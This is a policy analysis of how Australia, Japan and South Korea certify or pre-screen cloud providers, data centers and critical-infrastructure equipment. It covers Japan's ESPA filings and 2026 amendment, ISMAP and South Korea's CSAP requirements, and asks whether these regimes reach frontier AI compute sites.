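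There is evidence that the HCF screens companies at entry. By July 2022 only about half of the 15 companies on the government's data center purchasing panel had passed, and DigiCo needed eight months and a security upgrade to get SYD1 certified. Little is publicly known about what happens after certification. A host that wanted to use the model for frontier AI compute could cite AWS, Microsoft and Google as proof that large American companies will sign such terms, but it could not cite a case where the terms changed what one of them did.

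### The law of the parent's home country

The main objection to certifying foreign-owned companies is that a contract with the Australian government does not exempt them from their home country's laws. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid warrant, even if the data is stored abroad. If an American court issued a warrant for an Australian agency's files in Sydney, AWS could ask the court to narrow or cancel it in some circumstances, but its Australian certificate would not by itself be a defence.

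A foreign company can also withhold its service. Marcus Thompson, a retired Australian major general, made this argument after Facebook blocked news for Australian users in 2021. "Imagine if Facebook was a water utility or an energy company," he wrote, as quoted by Information Age. He wanted government agencies to buy Australian, with data storage at the center of the policy.

Providers usually answer that such demands are rare and that encryption limits the damage. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened. If an agency encrypts its files and keeps the key, the provider can hand over only unreadable copies. This works well for storage but is harder for a service that processes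 the data, because computers normally decrypt data before working on it.

The Australian government has shown its view of American warrants mostly through the agreements it has signed, which suggest that it does not seriously fear them. An agreement with the United States, in force since January 2024, sets out how each country's investigators may order data from the other's providers. Defence also chose AWS in 2024 to build a cloud for top-secret data, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years.

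There is also a practical case for keeping foreign providers. In 2021 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, warned against putting government data in too few places and noted that one company had won 79% of current data center contracts. Excluding foreign companies would have left agencies even more dependent on that company.

The legal objection is sound, and certification does not remove the risk. The Australian government has decided to accept that risk from an ally, though it would not accept it from China. The concern is different for frontier AI compute because the most valuable data on the site, the model weights, would usually already belong to the American company. Australia would have less reason to worry about a warrant for the weights than about a US order that stopped the developer from serving Australian customers or complying with Australian conditions.

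## How does Japan screen critical-infrastructure equipment before it is installed?

Japan's pre-screening applies whether or not a company consents, unlike Australia's HCF. Under Chapter III of the ESPA, a designated operator must wait while officials review its plans to install new equipment or outsource maintenance. Japan's parliament passed the Act in May 2022, and screening began on 17 May 2024.

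### From sectors to machines

The government decides which companies and equipment to screen in four steps. The Act names the sectors, the Cabinet picks types of business within each sector, ministers designate individual companies, and ministerial orders list the equipment.

The original Act covered 14 sectors. The American Chamber of Commerce in Japan's unofficial translation, *Act on Promotion of Ensuring Security by Taking Economic Measures* (2022), lists them as electricity, gas, oil, water, railways, trucking, international sea cargo, air transport, airports, telecommunications, broadcasting, postal services, finance and credit cards. After a cyberattack on the port of Nagoya in July 2023, the Diet added port transport as a 15th sector from 1 April 2025. An amendment passed in 2026 will add medical care by December 2027.

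In the electricity sector, for example, the Cabinet next defined businesses such as generation and transmission, and the responsible minister then set a criterion for designating companies in each. The Cabinet Office's *特定社会基盤事業者として指定された者* (2024) lists the companies designated as of February 2024. They include all ten companies that run the regional grids, and the generators that own a facility of at least 500 MW, a threshold chosen to cover most of the country's capacity. JERA, a partner in the Chiba AI project, is listed as a generator.

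Ministers generally designate operators based on how large a company is and how easily others could replace its service. They had designated 257 operators across the 15 sectors by 31 July 2025, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *基幹インフラ制度への医療分野の追加について*. A newly designated operator has six months before the duty to file begins.

The last step is to list the specified critical facilities, a term that covers devices and software as well as plant. A facility belongs on the list if it is critical to the stable supply of the service and someone outside Japan is likely to use it to interfere with that supply. The lists can be quite detailed. For credit card companies, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry listed six kinds of system, including those that receive payment messages, approve purchases and hold customer accounts. In July 2026 it proposed to drop two of them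 and narrow a third, because card payments could continue even if these systems failed, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *第３回基幹インフラに関する検討会合 議事のポイント・検討会合資料* (2026).

### When an operator has to file

The "introduction" of a specified critical facility supplied by another company triggers a filing, as does a contract to outsource the facility's critical maintenance, management or operation. A railway that replaces its traffic-control system and hires a contractor to maintain it would have to notify the government of both.

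Before the rules were final, businesses complained that "introduction" was undefined. In comments on the draft guidelines, the Japan Association of New Economy's *特定妨害行為の防止による特定社会基盤役務の安定的な提供の確保に関する基本指針（案）に関するパブコメ* (2023) asked whether a company's free use of an ordinary application, or use by a single employee, would count as introduction. The Basic Guidelines, which the Cabinet adopted in April 2023, settle at least the timing. A facility is introduced when its design, development, assembly and installation are complete and it goes into service.

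Under this definition, an operator can order, pay for and physically install a system before filing a notification, as long as the system is not yet serving customers.

In an emergency, an operator can install equipment first and send an urgent notification instead of the usual plan. It must show that the installation is urgent and necessary, that it has no alternative, and that it isn't trying to avoid filing the plan.

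### The review, step by step

The operator normally signs a contract with its vendor and then files an "introduction plan" with the minister responsible for its sector. For 30 days from the day the minister receives the plan, the operator may not put the facility into service or let the contractor start work. The minister can shorten this period if the plan does not need a full examination, or extend it to a maximum of four months from the day of receipt.

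During the review, the minister may ask the Prime Minister and other government bodies for their opinions. This matters because a transport ministry, for example, may know little about foreign intelligence services. The minister can also ask vendors and subcontractors for information directly, according to the Cabinet Office's *System for Ensuring Stable Provision of Specified Essential Infrastructure Services* (2025).

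If officials find no serious risk, the operator can go ahead when the waiting period ends. It doesn't receive a certificate, and the finding covers only the facility or contract in the plan.

If they do find one, the minister has until the waiting period ends to recommend that the operator change the plan, abandon it or take other protective measures. The operator then has ten days to say whether it accepts, and must give reasons if it does not. If the operator accepts, it files a revised plan and follows it. If it refuses, the minister can turn the recommendation into an order.

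Under Article 92 of the Act, an operator that installs a facility without filing, files false information or disobeys an order faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to ¥1 million, or both. The fine is tiny compared with the price of a power station's control system. The prison term is probably a stronger deterrent, as is the operator's need to stay on good terms with a ministry that also regulates its main business.

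### The legal test

The minister may make a recommendation only if the facility is "highly likely" to be used for what the Act calls specified interference actions. The American Chamber of Commerce in Japan translates the definition as "actions taken from outside of Japan to interfere with the stable provision" of an essential service. The interference must also relate to the installation or the outsourced maintenance.

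A foreign government that used a contractor's maintenance account to shut down a bank's payments would most clearly meet the test. A Japanese employee who sabotaged the same system on his own would not, because the interference would not come from abroad. A foreign spy who copied customer records while the system kept running would probably not meet it either, because the bank's service would remain stable. The test is about disruption, whereas much of Australia's HCF is about keeping data confidential.

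The Japanese phrase translated as "highly likely", *osore ga ōkii*, means roughly that the danger is large, and it does not obviously require a probability above 50%. One of the Cabinet Office's English guides uses "highly likely", while a Cabinet Office slide deck with the same title and date also uses "high risk". The second translation gives ministers more freedom to act against an attack that is unlikely but would be very damaging. Article 5 of the Act, however, limits controls to what is reasonably necessary for security and requires officials to consider the effect on business.

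Officials weigh the whole arrangement, so foreign ownership counts as evidence but doesn't decide the outcome. The test does not name any country or ban any class of vendor. A July 2026 draft revision of the Basic Guidelines says officials may consider, for example, a supplier's capital structure, business relationships, track record and location, and the nationality and employers of the people who will do the work.

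### What the operator must disclose

The introduction plan describes the facility, its functions, where it will stand and where the operator will use it. It also contains a good deal of information about other companies. The main items in the Cabinet Office guide are these:

| Subject | What the operator must report |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address and country of incorporation of the supplier or contractor |
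| Shareholders | Name, country and share of anyone who directly holds 5% or more of the votes |
| Officers | Name, date of birth and nationality, with a copy of a passport or similar document |
| Foreign-government business | The government's name and its share of sales, if it accounted for 25% or more in any of the last three business years |
| Manufacture | Country or territory of the factory or office that makes the equipment |
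| Maintenance work | Purpose, scope, place and dates |

"Foreign government" here also includes local governments, central banks and political parties. A software company that earns 30% of its revenue from a foreign ruling party would have to appear in the plan even if that country's government bought nothing from it.

The 5% and 25% figures are only thresholds for disclosure, so a supplier with a 40% foreign shareholder can still pass. A supplier can also fail because officials distrust its engineers or factory, even if it has no large shareholders.

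For equipment, the operator must also report the same facts about the makers of component facilities, which are parts designated by ministerial order. For maintenance, it must cover subcontractors at every tier that do critical work. It can omit some details about a subcontractor if it submits documents showing that it has taken specified precautions. The duty doesn't cover firms that only guard the building, whereas in Australia HCF assessors also look at guards and cleaners.

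Some vendors would rather not hand their directors' passports to a customer. They can send this and certain other information straight to the minister.

The ownership rule has a gap because it covers only direct holders of voting rights. If a Singapore company owns all of a supplier and a Chinese fund owns the Singapore company, the plan needs to name only the Singapore company. Officials can ask who owns the Singapore company, and the draft guidelines make that power clearer, but officials must first see a reason to ask.

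### Risk-management measures and foreign vendors

The operator also reports what it has done to reduce the risk. It ticks the measures it has taken on a checklist provided by ministries and attaches evidence, such as a contract or a manual. The Cabinet Office says that measures should be proportionate to the risk and that operators don't have to take all of them. An operator can also tick a box if it took a different measure of equal effect and explains what it did.

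The operator carries out some of the measures itself. For instance, it can check new equipment for malicious code and test it for weaknesses before putting it into service. These tests must be separate from the vendor's own.

Most of the others depend on the vendor. The operator confirms that the equipment maker has a reliable quality-assurance system, checks for unauthorized changes during manufacture, supplies security updates and will repair faults after the sale. It also confirms that maintenance contractors log their work and that someone checks the logs for unauthorized changes. It considers whether a contractor is financially stable and whether vendors have complied with Japanese law and international standards over the past three years.

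The Act puts the duty to file on the operator, which the minister has designated by name, and not on foreign vendors. The operator passes the measures on to a vendor by writing them into their contract, and the vendor may have to do the same with its component makers. If the vendor breaks the contract, the operator can sue it or stop buying from it.

One clause on the checklist deals directly with foreign governments. The vendor promises to tell the operator if a foreign law, or explicit or tacit instructions from an outsider, might cause it to break the contract. This asks less of the vendor than resisting its own government would, so the vendor is more likely to agree. But the clause would fail if the foreign government also ordered the vendor to keep quiet.

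The approach depends on the operator's bargaining power with its suppliers. A small software company will probably accept whatever terms a large Japanese bank sets. A global vendor with a standard contract may not, in which case the operator must find an equivalent measure, persuade officials that the remaining risk is small, or buy from someone else.

### A bank replaces its core system

The following bank and its vendors are hypothetical. Seto Bank is a designated operator, and the system that records its deposits and transfers is on the list of specified critical facilities. Seto wants to replace that system. It buys the software from Cascade, an American company, and the servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan. A Japanese contractor will maintain the system, and a subcontractor in India will monitor it overnight. Seto wants to switch to the new system on 1 April.

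If the review takes the usual 30 days, Seto could file at the end of February. But the Financial Services Agency, which screens banks, might extend the review to four months. To be safe, Seto should file by 1 December.

Seto's staff spend the autumn collecting documents. The plan lists a pension fund that holds 7% of the votes in Cascade but omits a founder who holds 4%. Seto also reports that a foreign tax authority provided 28% of Cascade's revenue two years ago. If the servers count as a component facility, Seto also needs the names, birth dates and nationalities of the Taiwanese manufacturer's directors. It then does the same for the Japanese contractor and the Indian subcontractor.

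Officials have no objection to Cascade, but they worry that the subcontractor's night staff in India could remotely stop every transfer. The agency extends the review and recommends that these staff have view-only access and that a team in Japan make any changes. Seto accepts within ten days, amends the maintenance contract and files a revised plan. It probably pays a little more for the night shift.

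The result would be much worse for Seto if the problem were in the servers. Seto installed them in its data center in October, since the law allowed it to do so before filing. If the agency recommended another manufacturer, the bank would have to write off the machines, cancel a contract and keep its old system running for perhaps another year.

The next year, a foreign fund buys 60% of Cascade. If this had happened between the filing and the switch-over, Seto would have had to report it, but only after the sale. Once the system is in service, the guide requires the bank to report changes to component facilities, and to file a new plan if a change amounts to a new installation. A new owner at the software supplier does not seem to require either. For maintenance, Seto must keep reporting changes at its contractors until the contract ends. It can report a contractor's new shareholder after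 the fact, but a contractor's move to another country needs review in advance.

Japan checks closely at the point of installation but pays much less attention to who owns the vendor afterwards. Australia's certified providers, by contrast, have to report a possible sale of their business before it happens.

### The record since May 2024

Operators made 972 prior filings and 195 after-the-fact reports between 17 May 2024 and 31 March 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *2024年度 事前届出件数及び事後報告件数*. The 972 filings include emergency notices and important changes to earlier plans, so there were fewer separate projects.

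| Ministry or agency | Installation | Maintenance | Total prior filings | Reports after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, Trade and Industry | 45 | 120 | 165 | 90 |
| Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism | 11 | 82 | 93 | 3 |
| Internal Affairs and Communications | 103 | 225 | 328 | 40 |
| Financial Services Agency, with Agriculture for its financial institutions | 33 | 353 | 386 | 62 |
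| Total | 192 | 780 | 972 | 195 |

About 80% of the filings concerned maintenance contracts, so officials mostly examine who will have access to a system. This makes the name "pre-screening of equipment" somewhat misleading. The financial sector made the most filings but started slowly. It had made only 35 by the end of June 2024, according to the Financial Services Agency's *経済安全保障上の対応*.

These figures do not include recommendations or orders, and there appears to be no public case of either. Nearly all the plans may have been safe, or officials may get what they want by talking to operators, which seems at least partly true. *経済安全保障の更なる推進に向けた提言* (January 2026), by an expert council that advises the government on the Act (経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議), describes how officials encouraged operators during filing and review to check or adopt measures such as entry controls at vendors' development and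 manufacturing sites, limits on access to systems, and anti-malware software.

The published figures don't include operators that change their plans after a phone call from the ministry, so it is hard to judge how strict the regime is. Officials have evidently influenced contracts and security practices, but outsiders can't tell whether they have made an operator drop a foreign vendor.

### Complaints from business, and the replies

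The most common complaint has been about paperwork. A plan can require documents from companies in several countries, including companies that have no direct relationship with the operator. Operators must also confirm shareholdings no more than two months before filing, which is awkward when a supplier checks its shareholder register only twice a year.

Operators have also been unsure who counts as the supplier. According to the council, some operators or their subsidiaries wrote the main application themselves and ran it on other companies' servers, operating systems and supporting software. An operator does not have to file for a facility it supplies to itself, but other companies had supplied parts of these facilities. Some operators therefore named the maker of a part as supplier of the whole facility, and then had to show that this company had taken precautions for a system it hadn't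 built. The 2026 amendment clarifies that operators must file in such cases.

Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for the Act, told a Diet committee on 13 May 2026 that the state could not simply impose burdens on private companies and had to work with them. She cited the ministries' advice desks, surveys of operators and repeated revisions of the official Q&A.

The Cabinet Secretariat papers from that July contain more specific concessions. The government planned to let operators confirm shareholdings up to six months before filing, and to stop asking for a director's documents again if nothing had changed. It also wanted a stricter rule requiring advance review whenever an operator added a new supplier to a filed plan. These changes were due to take effect in the winter of 2026–27.

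According to the same papers, operators have often already bought the equipment for a large system by the time they file. The draft guidelines, which the Cabinet was due to adopt in the autumn of 2026, would have operators consult the ministry while choosing suppliers, months before the formal filing. Early consultation would help both sides, since officials would probably find it easier to object to a vendor before the operator has paid it. But it would also move even more decisions out of the formal procedure, where at least the number of cases is public.

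When committees of both houses of the Diet approved the amendment in May and June 2026, they also passed resolutions warning that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated, and named Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example. The resolutions called for stronger protection in each infrastructure sector and asked the government to consider whether the screening was adequate. Onoda replied that her officials would use information about software weaknesses from the National Cybersecurity Office in their reviews, and that ministers could issue recommendations after a facility was in service if they found it necessary. In this exchange, the Diet and the minister treated advanced AI as a threat to banks and power stations, and did not discuss whether the computers that run it needed screening.

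## Does Japan's screening reach cloud services and AI data centers?

Japan's screening reaches a cloud provider only through its customers. If a designated operator, such as a bank, runs a specified critical facility on a cloud service, it must tell the government about the provider. A company does not have to file merely because it owns a data center, sells cloud computing or trains AI models. The government considered new rules for data centers when it revised the ESPA in 2026 but postponed them.

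### How a cloud provider enters a filing

The filing forms suit a machine in a known building better than a cloud service. In its April 2025 guide, the Cabinet Office tells operators to give at least the prefecture where the facility is located, or the equivalent district abroad. But a cloud provider may spread one customer's system over several buildings and move it between them.

In July 2026 the government proposed clearer instructions, according to that month's Cabinet Secretariat papers. If the critical facility is a cloud service, the operator would give the service's region (the provider's local group of data centers) as its location. If a component facility is in a data center, the operator would give the data center's location and the name of the company that runs it. The instructions were due to take effect in the winter of 2026–27.

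Filing by region lets a provider move a customer's system between nearby buildings without making the plan inaccurate, but officials may not learn which buildings the system uses unless they ask. Officials get the data-center company's name under the second instruction, but that company does not seem to count as a supplier, so the operator would not have to report the company's shareholders or directors.

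Who counts as the supplier depends on what the operator buys. Suppose Seto Bank, the hypothetical bank that bought its core system from the software company Cascade, moved that system to the cloud. The rules would probably apply as follows:

| What Seto buys | Supplier of the critical facility | How the cloud provider appears in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A complete banking system that the cloud provider sells as an online service | The cloud provider | As the main supplier |
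| Cascade's software, which Seto runs on rented cloud machines | Cascade | As a component supplier, if the ministry has designated that component |
| Only the cloud machines, because Seto writes the software itself | Seto | As a component supplier, on the same condition |

In the last arrangement, Seto supplies the facility to itself, but under the 2026 amendment it would still have to file if the rented machines include designated parts.

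Many companies also hire a contractor to set up and manage their cloud systems. Under the Cabinet Office guide, the operator must identify anyone who plays an important role between itself and the supplier, including anyone who checks the security measures and could change how the facility functions. A contractor with administrator rights over Seto's cloud account would qualify, so the filing can cover at least some of the people who use the control plane.

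### What a hyperscaler has to reveal

A hyperscaler that counts as a supplier must provide the same information as any other vendor. It may not have to reveal much about its parent company, because the plan covers only direct shareholders. If Seto's supplier is the hyperscaler's wholly owned Japanese subsidiary, the plan lists the parent and the subsidiary's directors, but not the parent's directors or shareholders.

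A hyperscaler with business customers all over the world is also unlikely to reach the 25% threshold for reporting sales to a foreign government.

The security checklist is harder to apply to a cloud. A hyperscaler is unlikely to let a bank's engineers take its servers apart to test them for weaknesses. For components, the bank can rely on tests by the supplier of the main facility, which might be Cascade in this example. Otherwise, the bank might offer an independent auditor's report on the cloud service as an equivalent measure. Officials would then have to decide whether the report is good enough, and that decision probably matters more than anything they learn from the list of directors.

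### An AI site without a designated customer

The ESPA's 15 sectors don't include cloud computing or data centers. Hamamoto's *Data Centers, Cloud, and IoT in Japan's Economic Security, from Primary Sources* (2026) concludes that the law covers them only through the telecommunications sector, as part of a network company's critical equipment. Hamamoto's company sells compliance software, so he has a commercial interest. But Newspim's *日, 데이터센터·클라우드 '국가 인증제' 도입* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, also says that Japan had no system for directly regulating companies that run data centers or clouds.

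A designated telecommunications company has to file when it installs listed network equipment. If it also rents AI chips to a model developer, the screening doesn't cover that business unless the chips are part of a listed facility.

The same limit applies at the Chiba AI campus, although JERA, the partner that would supply its electricity, is a designated operator. JERA would have to file for a new listed control system at one of its power stations, but not for the campus's Dell servers.

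An AI model could come under the screening if a designated operator relied on it for an essential service. In July 2026, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) proposed keeping credit card fraud detection systems on the screening list only where a failure could disrupt payments, for example because the system directly decides whether to approve a purchase. If a card company used an American developer's model for that decision, the company would probably have to file and name its vendors. The proposed rule would exempt a model that only flagged purchases for staff to look at the next day.

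Even in the first case, officials would review the card company's system, not the cluster where the developer trained the model. The legal test also concerns disruption of the card service, so theft of the model's weights alone would not meet it. A training site with no designated customer was therefore outside the regime in late 2026.

### The revision of 2025 and 2026

The ESPA required the government to review the law three years after it took effect (松本, 鈴木 and 石川, 2025, *経済安全保障推進法の 2026年以降改正に向けた動向*). On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told Onoda, the minister responsible, to start work on amendments quickly.

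In an early paper for the government's expert council, dated December 2025, the Cabinet Secretariat argued that Japan should protect data centers and cloud services from hostile acts originating abroad. It valued the Japanese cloud market at about ¥1.75 trillion in 2024. It also suggested using data-center and cloud companies to find out where Japan's data centers are, which implies that the government did not know all of their locations.

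The expert council developed these ideas in *経済安全保障推進法改正に関する提言骨子（データセキュリティ）*, an outline of 16 January 2026. It found gaps in the protection of two kinds of privately held data: sensitive personal data, such as genomes, medical records and locations, and data that essential services need in order to run. For the second kind, it recommended improving the existing screening. That recommendation led to the new filing instructions for cloud services.

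The council was less worried about technical information and trade secrets, because Japan's export-control and unfair-competition laws already cover them to some extent. Model weights would normally belong in this group. The council did not discuss them, but its reasoning suggests it would have left their protection to those laws.

The outline also proposed measures for large amounts of any type of data held in data centers and clouds. Providers might have to manage risks in their supply chains and report where their data centers are. The council cautioned that new rules should not restrict business more than necessary, because Japan promotes the free flow of data between countries, and that officials should first study foreign rules and the precautions that providers already take.

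The government seems to have heeded these cautions, at least for 2026. The bill the Cabinet approved on 19 March contained no new duties for data-center or cloud companies. In April Onoda told the lower house that the government was still studying the council's proposals, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について*.

The bill dealt mainly with other matters. It extended support to services needed to supply critical goods, added medical care to the screening, and created a think tank and a public-private council, according to MLex's *Japanese cabinet approves draft bill to amend Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026). It also set up a program for projects abroad, in which the state takes on some of the risk of losses by working through the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026).

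The revision affects data centers most directly through this overseas program. The government designed the program with ports and data centers for AI development in mind, according to Nippon.com's *重要事業、企業の海外展開促進* (2026). The new law may therefore help a Japanese company build an AI data center abroad, but it adds no security conditions for one that a foreign company builds in Japan.

The lower house passed an amended version on 19 May 2026, and the upper house completed its passage on 10 June. The government promulgated it on 17 June as Act No. 38 of 2026. Its parts take effect at different times:

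| Part of the law | Takes effect |
|---|---|
| New duty on the government to review its powers | 17 June 2026 |
| Operators may file as soon as the minister designates them | One month after promulgation |
| Other changes to the screening, including the rule on self-supplied facilities | By 17 December 2026 |
| General deadline for the rest of the law | By 17 June 2027 |
| Screening of medical care | By 17 December 2027 |

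The lower house added the review duty during the debate. The duty requires the government to examine promptly what else it should do to prevent economic activity from harming national or public safety, and then to act on the result. Committees in both houses asked the government to use this clause to study AI-assisted cyberattacks on essential services. The clause is broad enough to cover data centers, but it does not itself give ministers any power over them.

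### Subsidies for cloud programs

Under Chapter II of the ESPA, the government pays companies to strengthen the supply of "specified critical materials". These are goods that Japan needs, whose supply could be cut off, and for which it depends too heavily on foreign suppliers or may come to do so. In December 2022 the Cabinet included "cloud programs", the software on which cloud services run, among the first 11 such materials. According to Hamamoto, the aim is for Japan to have its own cloud software instead of depending almost entirely on foreign hyperscalers.

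A company applies by submitting a supply plan to METI. If METI approves the plan, the company can receive grants, low-interest loans, investment in its shares or credit guarantees. In April 2024, METI announced grants of up to ¥50.1 billion for the Japanese cloud company Sakura Internet and up to ¥10.2 billion for the telecommunications company KDDI to build computing capacity for AI. By 14 July 2026, the government had approved 151 plans across all the materials, with grants of up to about ¥1.68 trillion in total.

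The conditions are relatively light. Companies report on their progress every year, and ministries review the reports. For five materials, including semiconductors and batteries, the government also requires applicants to take measures against technology leaks before it approves their plans. Cloud programs were not among the five in January 2026, according to the expert council's final recommendations. The council explained that the requirement protects core technologies in which Japan has an advantage. Cloud programs were probably left out because Japan is trying to catch up in cloud computing.

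Chapter II also gives the state a much stronger emergency power. If private companies can no longer secure the supply of a critical material, the state can buy factories or equipment and pay a company to run them. A 2025 order set the necessary rules. In principle this power could apply to cloud programs, but it is a way to keep a service available and would be an awkward way to regulate a data center that is operating normally.

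The 2026 amendment gives ministers the milder option of requesting cooperation when the supply of a material may be at risk, according to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 summary. The council had proposed that ministers also gather information when a supplier was planning to close or move abroad.

Subsidies can reach AI chips more directly than screening does, because the company that receives the money often owns the chips. METI could probably make strong protection of model weights a condition of a grant, even if the applicant had no designated customers. But a company that doesn't want the money can ignore the terms. The Chiba partners intend to raise private finance from Apollo, and a well-funded American developer may prefer to pay for its own chips if the conditions are strict.

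### ISMAP and the government's own cloud

Japan's closest counterpart to Australia's HCF is the Information system Security Management and Assessment Program (ISMAP), a register of cloud services that meet the government's security standards. Ministries must in principle buy cloud services from this register, so a provider that isn't on it will struggle to win government work.

ISMAP-LIU, a simpler version of ISMAP, covers software services that agencies use for low-risk tasks. Japan introduced it because fully assessing every small service would have made registration very slow.

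ISMAP registers cloud services, so a data-center landlord that only rents out space has nothing to register. Australia's HCF instead certifies companies, including these landlords, and its Strategic certificate has ownership and control conditions that ISMAP lacks. Japanese officials consider supplier risks partly through a separate 2018 agreement between ministries on buying IT, which does not name particular companies or countries.

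The government sets further requirements for Government Cloud, the shared system it provides for ministries and local authorities. The Digital Agency, which runs government IT policy, applied 305 technical requirements in its 2023 selection. It accepted AWS and other foreign providers, as well as Sakura Internet, whose service went into full operation on 27 March 2026. Foreign ownership therefore does not disqualify a provider from hosting Japanese government systems.

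Hamamoto expects the standards to spread to private business, because government contractors will pass them on to their own suppliers. That could affect a cloud company that has many government contractors as customers. It would have little effect on a data center that an AI developer uses only for its own training runs.

### A planned certificate for data centers

In October 2026 the government returned to the proposals it had left out of the bill. RYT9's *ญี่ปุ่นจ่อแก้กฎหมาย* (2026), relaying a report from the Kyodo news agency, described a plan to require holders of large datasets to notify the government before they pass sensitive personal data to others. Two weeks later Nikkei reported that ministries also wanted to certify data centers and cloud services.

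The certificate would be open to companies with data centers in Japan and to cloud providers with servers there, according to Newspim. Officials would look at each company, its precautions against leaks and where its equipment comes from. The government would then advise banks, hospitals and research institutes that hold important personal data to use certified providers.

Using a certified provider would be voluntary, as SBS' *일, 데이터센터·클라우드에 '안전인증제'* (2026) also reports. But the planned law would let the government recommend or order a halt if it found that a company was storing important personal data in a risky way. A hospital supervised this way would have good reason to choose a certified data center.

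The main purpose is to keep such data away from providers under Chinese or Russian influence. The ministries plan to draw on JC-STAR, a Japanese security label for internet-connected devices. Its rules don't exclude any country, but no Chinese product is known to have received the label. A certificate could likewise have neutral rules that Chinese providers are unlikely to satisfy.

The government plans to submit the bill to the Diet session that opens in January 2027, and to start certification that year or later. If it does, Japan would have its first procedure for examining data-center companies directly, including landlords that the present screening barely covers. But the reported plan relies on customers with sensitive personal data to make the certificate worth having. An American developer that rents a whole site to train its models would have no such customers there, so it would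 lose little by leaving the site uncertified.

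## What did South Korea's cloud security certification require, and who passed?

South Korea has certified cloud services for its public bodies since 2016 through the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP). CSAP examines the service and the data centers, staff and equipment behind it. Under an April 2026 decision, it is due to run until July 2027, when the National Intelligence Service (NIS) will take over. CSAP's published control areas don't include who owns the provider, but no large foreign provider held a certificate until late 2024.

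### The law and the agencies behind it

CSAP started under a ministry notice and first covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent computers, storage and networks. The government added software as a service (SaaS) in July 2018 and remote desktops in November 2020, according to an April 2026 report by ZDNet Korea.

The National Assembly gave the scheme a statutory basis in December 2021 by amending the Act on the Development of Cloud Computing and Protection of its Users (the Cloud Computing Act). The amendment empowered the Ministry of Science and ICT to certify services, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. It took effect on 12 January 2023. The Act's contents list now shows certification under Article 23-2 and its revocation under Article 23-3 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2022). CSAP therefore has a firmer legal footing than Australia's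 HCF.

The ministry sets the policy and criteria. The Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), which belongs to the ministry, assesses services and issues certificates. Oh's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Briefing on Revised Cloud Computing Notification* reports that the amended law also led to new assessment bodies and to fees for applicants. By 2026 there were three such bodies, including the Korea Association for ICT Promotion.

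### Why companies called it a double check

The National Intelligence Service (NIS) runs a separate review. Any public body that plans a new IT system has to submit it to the NIS. If the system uses a private company's cloud, the NIS must confirm that the cloud service meets its conditions. A February 2026 ZDNet Korea article describes two ways to get this confirmation.

On the first route, KISA certifies the service before the public body adopts it. The NIS receives the certificate with the request and approves the service without further steps. On the second route, the public body sets up the cloud system first and asks a supervising agency or a specialist assessor to examine it. The NIS then does its own check before the system goes into operation. This route is harder, and the public body risks paying for a system it can't use. Cloud companies therefore treat CSAP as compulsory.

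Companies complained of double regulation, and the April report describes the NIS check as a further hurdle after certification. This is hard to reconcile with the account that the NIS approves certified services without further steps, in which case the second check should add little work. In both accounts, certification is the normal route into the public sector. The NIS also has some influence over certification, because CSAP's criteria require NIS-certified equipment.

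### How a service gets its certificate

The provider applies to KISA, whose assessors review its documents and then inspect its sites to see whether it follows its own security policies. The provider must correct every defect they find before KISA issues the certificate. The process takes several months. The certificate lasts five years, but the provider must pass a follow-up assessment every year to keep it.

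AWS is a fairly typical example. KISA evaluated it in December 2024 and completed a reassessment in March 2025, according to Sung's *AWS achieves Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) low-tier certification*. The certificate runs from 28 March 2025 to 27 March 2030.

The number of controls, or security measures that assessors check, depends on the type of service and on the level of certificate. The February article gives these counts, which it attributes to KISA:

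| Certificate | Areas | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| IaaS, full | 14 | 116 |
| Remote desktops, full | 14 | 110 |
| IaaS or remote desktops, low tier | 14 | 64 |
| SaaS, standard | 13 | 79 |
| SaaS, simple | 11 | 31 |
| SaaS, low tier | 11 | 30 |

Some sources give an older count of 117 controls for infrastructure services, which appears in slides from about 2019 that Digital Daily published. The ministry merged or deleted some items in its 2023 revision, such as rules on rewarding and penalizing staff, which probably explains the difference.

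Most of the 14 areas would be familiar to any security auditor. They include staff, suppliers, incident response, access control, network security and physical security. The last area, the security requirements of state bodies, caused nearly all the difficulty for foreign companies.

### The requirements that kept foreign providers out

These extra requirements for public-sector services are in the fourth annex to the ministry's notice. They cover where data is kept, who has administrator access, how networks are separated and what access foreigners may have.

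Physical separation was the biggest obstacle. Before 2023, a provider had to serve public bodies from hardware that it didn't share with private customers. American providers had data centers in South Korea but ran all their customers on shared systems, and their headquarters' policies were against building separate ones for the government (Park, 2022, *ICT ministry hit for allowing Amazon, Microsoft to enter public cloud market*). Korean companies such as KT, Naver and NHN built separate systems and divided the public market among themselves.

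The ministry's notice also requires the provider to keep its systems, backups and data in South Korea. In its *Public Consultation on Amendments to Korea’s Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP)* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the January 2023 version required operations and management staff to be in the country too, even for the lowest tier. According to the Chamber, no major cloud company, including the leading Korean ones, duplicated these teams in every country where it operated.

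The staff rule matters because operations staff use the control plane. Read literally, the rule would prohibit the remote support from abroad that Australia's HCF allows.

Providers must also encrypt public-sector data with technology validated in South Korea. In practice this means two Korean ciphers, ARIA and SEED, according to the software industry group BSA (2024). Most of the world uses AES instead. The American trade association CCIA objected that ARIA is almost unknown outside South Korea, so foreign companies would have to build expertise they could use in only one market (CCIA's *Revision of Notice on Security Certification of Cloud Computing Services* (2024)). CCIA complained about cost and compatibility but did not claim that ARIA was weak.

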